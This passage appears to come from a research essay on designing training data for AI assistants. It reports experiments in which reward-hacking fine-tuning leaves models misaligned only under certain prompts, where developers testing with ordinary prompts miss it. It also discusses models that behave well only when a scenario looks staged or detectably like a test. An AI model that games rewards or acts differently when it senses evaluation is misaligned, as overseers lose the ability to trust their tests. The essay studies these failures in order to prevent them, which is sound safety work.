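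In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, all with a system prompt that asked the model only to get past the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under the same prompt, close to the 4.3% rate before fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced four fifths of the examples with the model's own good answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt was only 4.5%, so a developer who tested only with that prompt would have missed the increase. These figures are each run's highest rate during training, averaged over three runs. The experiment used one small model, but the pattern also appeared with harmless traits and in an image classifier.

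In the bad examples, the kind of task and the special prompt always occur together, so either could explain the behavior. Clarke and colleagues propose that training by default ties the behavior to the task, which is more prominent than the prompt and is absent from general questions. The good examples contain the task without the behavior, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the prompt. Consistent with this, good examples that closely resembled the bad ones had the strongest effect, and math word problems had none.

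Safety training on staged scenarios has the same structure, except that the behavior is now a good one, such as stopping to object, and the condition it occurs with is the staged look. Ordinary agent tasks, in which the model rightly just does the work, take the place of the clean examples. These tasks teach the model that being an agent with an inbox is no reason to stop and object. But the scenarios differ from ordinary work in both the temptation and the staging, so the model can't learn from the added tasks which of the two matters. If the staging is more conspicuous, the model may learn to object because of the staging rather than the temptation. Nobody has yet tested whether the result extends to good behavior in this way.

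This also means that reviewing a batch of data in isolation can be misleading. The good answers were all harmless, and a model trained only on the bad answers also looked nearly harmless.

### Crossing realism with temptation

The direct remedy is to cross realism with temptation, as with tools and harmfulness.

| | Looks staged | Looks like real use |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to misbehave | Decline or object | Decline or object |
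| No temptation | Do the work | Do the work |

Honeypot-style training fills the upper left cell and ordinary work fills the lower right. The lower left, staged scenarios with no opportunity to do wrong, is easy to add. The developer keeps the invented company and its melodramatic emails, removes the opportunity, and rewards the model for finishing the quarterly summary. The rule "be suspicious of anything staged" then no longer works, but the model could still misbehave in realistic settings because its training included no temptations there.

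The upper right cell is hard to fill. Records of real use are one source, but they contain few serious temptations. If one conversation in 100,000 offers an agent a good opportunity for fraud, a million conversations contain ten such opportunities. A developer can instead insert a temptation into a real record, but the rest of that record shows what happened without it. Once the model does something the original assistant did not, someone has to invent the replies and tool outputs, so the scenario is partly staged again.

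Even unaltered conversations contain signs of their origin. Li and colleagues had six models generate transcripts from the same source of real conversations and then judge all the transcripts. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove the differences between model families. The earlier advice to have the same writers produce both halves of a pair therefore applies to models too, and one model should write or rewrite the examples in all four cells.

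A model may recognize a training example as a test even when it looks realistic to a person. The developer could ask the model to rate each example as test or real use, then revise the examples until the tempting and ordinary ones receive similar ratings. The questions need careful wording, because Li and colleagues found that wording that works well for one model can do little better than chance on another. The ratings would miss any sign of staging that influences the model without affecting its ratings, so a classifier on the model's internal activity would be a useful second check.

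### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer has training data with a known fault, such as code that passes its tests by cheating, and no practical way to clean it. Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies that worked against misalignment from reward hacking, deliberately adds a cue to such data. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) edits the training prompts to request the unwanted behavior, for instance by asking for code that works only on the provided test case. The developer leaves that instruction out when using the trained model.

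Tan and colleagues (2025) suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. A model that already cheats when asked needs little adjustment to fit an example of cheating on request, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. This would also explain Wichers and colleagues' advice to try several instructions before training and keep the one that best elicits the unwanted behavior.

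Unwanted behavior can return even when the developer keeps the training prompt out of deployment, because similar prompts can also trigger it and the developer can't exclude them all. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against insecure code still gave broadly misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You write insecure code", a sentence that neither appeared in training nor asked for misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports the same weakness in two other common remedies, diluting the bad data with harmless examples and training on good behavior afterward. All three remedies reduced misbehavior on ordinary questions, but some of it returned in contexts resembling the training data. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, which used an inoculation prompt, a different prompt that resembled it still produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time.

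If a developer also put the inoculation prompt on some good examples, so that the prompt no longer predicted the bad behavior, the model would learn to disregard the instruction, and the bad examples would become surprising again.

Inoculation is also unsuitable for staged safety scenarios. Openly labeling each scenario as a test would give the model an even clearer cue and tie to that cue the behavior the developer wants everywhere.

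## Dividing a data budget between coverage and control

Filling an empty cell in the assistant's data takes work, especially if the new cases are to be realistic. A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more environments, more examples in each environment, or more careful label checking.

### An idealized budget

Fisher's crop trials become a simple model of this choice once each item has a price. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a single average, such as how often an office agent ought to ask before acting. They pick E environments at random and collect n examples in each. The expected squared error of the estimate is

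B/E + W/(E × n)

where B is the variance between environments and W the variance within them. If a new environment costs c and an example costs 1, a budget of T buys E = T/(c + n) environments. Substituting this gives an error of

(cB + W + nB + cW/n) / T

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of examples per environment is

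n = √(cW/B)

The budget does not appear in this formula, so a developer who gets more money should buy more environments and keep the number of examples in each the same.

Suppose simulating a new workplace, with its inbox, files and tools, uses as much of the budget as writing 100 examples. If W = 4, B = 1 and the budget is 12,000, the best n is √400 = 20.

| Environments | Examples in each | Total examples | Error |
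|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 0.100 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.012 |
| 114 | 5 | 570 | 0.016 |

The plan with ten environments has more than five times as many examples as the best plan and about eight times the error. Halving or doubling n from its optimal value raises the error by only 7%, so rough estimates of B and W from a small pilot would be good enough.

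Independent labeling mistakes average out, so they only add to W. Even if they doubled W, the best achievable error would rise only from 0.012 to 0.014. Mistakes that all the reviewers share can do more damage because they don't average out. Suppose the reviewers know the ten environments well but not the 100, and a common misconception shifts every label in the 100 by 0.3. This adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the error, for a total of 0.102, which eliminates the advantage of the wider plan.

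More careful checking may then be the best use of the budget. If it makes each example five times as expensive but removes the bias, the best plan uses about 82 environments with nine examples each and has an error of 0.018. By this calculation, removing a shared bias justifies the fivefold cost per example if the bias is larger than about 0.075.

All this is about estimating an average, so it only illustrates the training of a neural network, which has to learn a rule. A model can follow the right rule on average and still fail badly in one kind of workplace. Suppose 3% of workplaces have some condition that changes the right answer, such as a legal duty to keep certain records. If ten workplaces are picked at random, there is a 74% chance that none of them has the condition, and collecting more examples from the same ten would not change that. With 100 workplaces, the chance falls to 5%.

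### Robots in new rooms

The closest measurements come from robotics. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports on more than 40,000 demonstrations recorded with a hand-held gripper and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, the researchers separately varied the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations.

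Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more environments improved performance in new ones. Using all the demonstrations from each environment rather than half made little difference. Recording more objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but with 16 environments, four objects in each were hardly better than one.

When each environment had its own object, performance stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations for eight environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. That is about 50 per environment, which fits the formula's prediction that the useful number per environment does not depend on how many environments there are. Four people then spent one afternoon collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The robots succeeded in about 90% of trials with new objects in new places.

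In this design, each object appears in only one environment, so the two factors are completely correlated. The correlation did no harm because the robot had the same task everywhere, so neither factor predicted what it should do. The same kind of pairing caused complete failure in the experiment by Xing and colleagues in which each of ten viewpoints had its own task.

Thirty-two environments were enough for 90% success, but a safety behavior may need to be far more reliable. The team predicts from its fitted curve that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, about 37 times as many. The result also depended on pretraining. On the water task, a robot with a pretrained vision network scored 0.90, while one whose vision network was trained only on the demonstrations scored 0.03.

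Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, collected some of the variation without operating a robot. They trained a robot's vision network partly on still images of scenes under different viewpoints, lighting and clutter. With ten variations of each scene, the success rate from new camera positions rose from 27% with 100 scenes to 43% with 10,000. With 10,000 scenes, increasing the number of variations from five to 20 raised the success rate from 38% to 48%.

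Doubling the number of scenes thus added between two and three percentage points on average, and doubling the variations of each scene added five. The tests changed the camera position, and the variations supplied new camera positions, so the larger gain is not evidence for collecting more examples in each environment. The "environments" to multiply in the formula are the conditions that will differ in use. For the assistant, a hundred new companies with the same tools and the same style of system prompt might count as one environment.

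Yang and colleagues also got more out of existing data. Adding DROID, a large robot dataset that shows each moment from two cameras, to ordinary training helped little with new viewpoints. On two tasks, success was 40 points higher when they also trained the network to represent two views of the same moment similarly. The invariance methods in the image benchmarks were given only the environment each picture came from. Yang and colleagues' training also used the fact that two different pictures show the same situation, which indicates much more directly what to ignore.

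### Distinct instructions and repeated examples

Similar experiments with language models vary the number of distinct instructions. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) trained small models to apply a replacement rule to a string of letters. For example, replacing "aa" with "bac" turns "caaba" into "cbacba". Every training set had a million examples. Models trained on fewer than 300 different rules always failed on new rules, however many examples they had of each. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded, even with few examples per rule.

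The rules also had to vary in how repetitive their patterns were. Models trained on up to 500 rules that all involved highly repetitive patterns, such as "aaabbbccc", never learned to apply rules with less repetitive patterns. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports that more rules helped when the input was restricted instead. When every training string contained the pattern exactly once, accuracy on strings with up to 20 occurrences was 71% with 2,000 rules and zero with 500.

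Some of this variation takes almost no effort to add. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models fine-tuned on the puzzle game Sokoban with the same instructions every time did badly when the instructions changed. Putting randomly chosen words into the training instructions largely solved the problem.

With real data, the benefits were smaller and depended on the test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 20,000 coding examples, and it averaged 64.2 on programming benchmarks. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the score to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 achieved with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 instead gave 64.5. The 0.7-point lead over the larger dataset is too small to mean much on benchmarks of a few hundred problems, but the better mixture did at least as well with about a quarter of the data.

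In another of their experiments, a model trained on 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 varied examples averaged 44.9 across a range of tests, while a model trained on 80,000 reasoning problems averaged 41.7. Without the tests of instruction following, the model trained on the larger set scored higher, averaging 51.6 compared with 49.0 for the mixture. The varied examples had mostly taught instruction following, which the reasoning problems did not teach.

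Newer work on reasoning seems to contradict the case for diversity. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on another model's step-by-step solutions to math problems. Sampling 128 solutions to each of 500 problems worked about as well as sampling four to each of 16,000. Training on solutions with wrong final answers gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on correct ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training updates, making more passes over a smaller set of such solutions works better than making fewer passes over a larger set.

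The models in these experiments probably had to learn different things. In the string task, the answer depends on the rule, so a model has to see many rules to learn how to use a new one. Yu and colleagues argue that their solutions mainly teach a way of working through a problem, which is much the same for every problem. Even there, some range in difficulty helps, since *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that models trained on only very easy or only very hard math problems generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

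Refusal training is closer to the string task, because the right response depends on the request and its context. The tolerance for wrong answers is also unlikely to carry over to refusal training, because a wrongly labeled refusal demonstrates the wrong decision, while a solution with an arithmetic slip still demonstrates step-by-step reasoning. In the trading-voyage experiment, a few examples of the wrong decision were enough to change the model's motive.

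### When the topic changes

A change of topic matters more if the standard for a good answer changes with it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on people's preferences between answers to engineering questions, then tested them on cooking questions. The models generally did about as well on cooking. The performance gap was much larger when the team trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In one case, an AI judge preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 90% of Reddit posts but only 58% of news articles.

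The most effective remedy was to train on a larger model's summaries of news articles. This raised the figure for news to 83%, and a tenth of the summaries worked just as well. The same training raised the figure for Reddit posts to 96%, higher than for any of the models trained on Reddit data without the larger model's help, so much of the gain must have come from better-written answers rather than from the coverage of news. Better-written answers also made a large difference when Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its responses. The drawback was that the models' summaries of any one text became nearly identical in meaning.

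The good results on cooking may be partly due to how the judge graded the answers. Models trained on engineering questions often answered cooking questions like engineers, explaining how to manage heat and fat. The judge tended to accept these answers as helpful, though a cook might not have.

### The price of a label

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and AI preference data at equal cost. They put the cost of a human-labeled example at $1.30. A synthetic example, including the conversation, cost one or two cents. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first $400. On helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data only at $13,000, and for only two of the three models tested. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources did no better on average than using the better one alone.

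These results do not show that AI labels are more accurate than human ones. The models also learned to imitate the preferred responses, so the results depend on the quality of the responses as well as the labels. The human summarization data dates from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. An AI judge also scored the results.

The two sources may also make different kinds of mistakes. The AI labeler voted 32 times on each pair of responses, and about 90% of its votes agreed with the majority. Repeated votes remove random errors, but if the model misunderstands a situation in the same way every time, its votes will agree on the wrong label. Using one model to label every environment can therefore easily introduce the shared bias in the budget example.

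People do not always agree either. When two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs of responses, they chose the same response 80% of the time for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. Guessing would give about 50%. These were ordinary chats and Reddit posts, and reviewers will probably agree less about whether an agent should act on an ambiguous email. Wide coverage also does not make up for using the wrong standard, since the difficult conversations in OpenAI's study brought no significant gain when the reward was for general helpfulness.

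### Easy cases as a guide to hard ones

For some tasks, nobody can give reliable labels at a reasonable price. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two options. Developers can break the task into parts that people can check, or train on easier tasks and hope the behavior carries over to the hard ones. The evidence for the second option, called easy-to-hard generalization, is mixed.

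Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested it with a measure of difficulty borrowed from school exams. The measure assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The team estimated both quantities from the results of thousands of models, sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The training helped most at neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test levels widened, and some models ended up worse than before fine-tuning. The questions that people consider hard often differed from those that were hard for models, which may help explain why Hase and others had earlier found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data.

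The experiment was a severe test because the smallest dataset had only about 76 questions per level, and the models had already been through instruction training, so they had little left to gain. Still, the results give developers no reason to expect that training an agent to refuse obvious fraud will teach it to recognize subtle fraud.

A new format may be a bigger obstacle to generalization than a harder problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that models transferred a procedure to larger problems in the same format more easily than to another format. Moving from chats to agent tasks involves both a new format and harder problems.

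Stating the rule explicitly can help. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find violations of coding rules that a simple program can detect, then tested them on practices that are harder to check. Transfer depended on including the specific rule in each prompt. A model trained on the same 50,000 examples with a general request to find quality problems scored zero on the hard practices, though this may be partly because the scoring required it to identify the right kind of problem. Similarly, the assistant's developer could include the relevant policy in each training prompt, but would then also have to test the model without the policy, because its presence could become a cue.

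Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods on hard cases that contain a spurious cue. The unsupervised methods look for a consistent set of answers without using labels. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. On math problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

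In one encouraging easy-to-hard result, Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the classifier could then tell malicious computer scripts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.67. A developer without correct labels for the scripts could not have known which of these results they were getting. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model. Those methods may do better, but they would be just as hard to check.

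Developers can avoid part of the problem by building cases whose answers they already know. If a writer takes an ordinary payroll task and hides a fraudulent payment among 40 files, the label is certain even though a reviewer might never find the payment. Developers can also use such cases to measure how reliable reviewers and AI labelers are in each new environment, including mistakes they all share, before paying for thousands of labels there. They should do this before any automated search for rare cases, because the search could magnify the labelers' mistakes. Constructed cases work only for kinds of harm that the writer understands. If writers disagree about whether an agent should report a suspicious payment or only decline to process it, the developer has to settle that question first, and the money may be better spent on a few days with an accountant and a lawyer than on another hundred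 workplaces.
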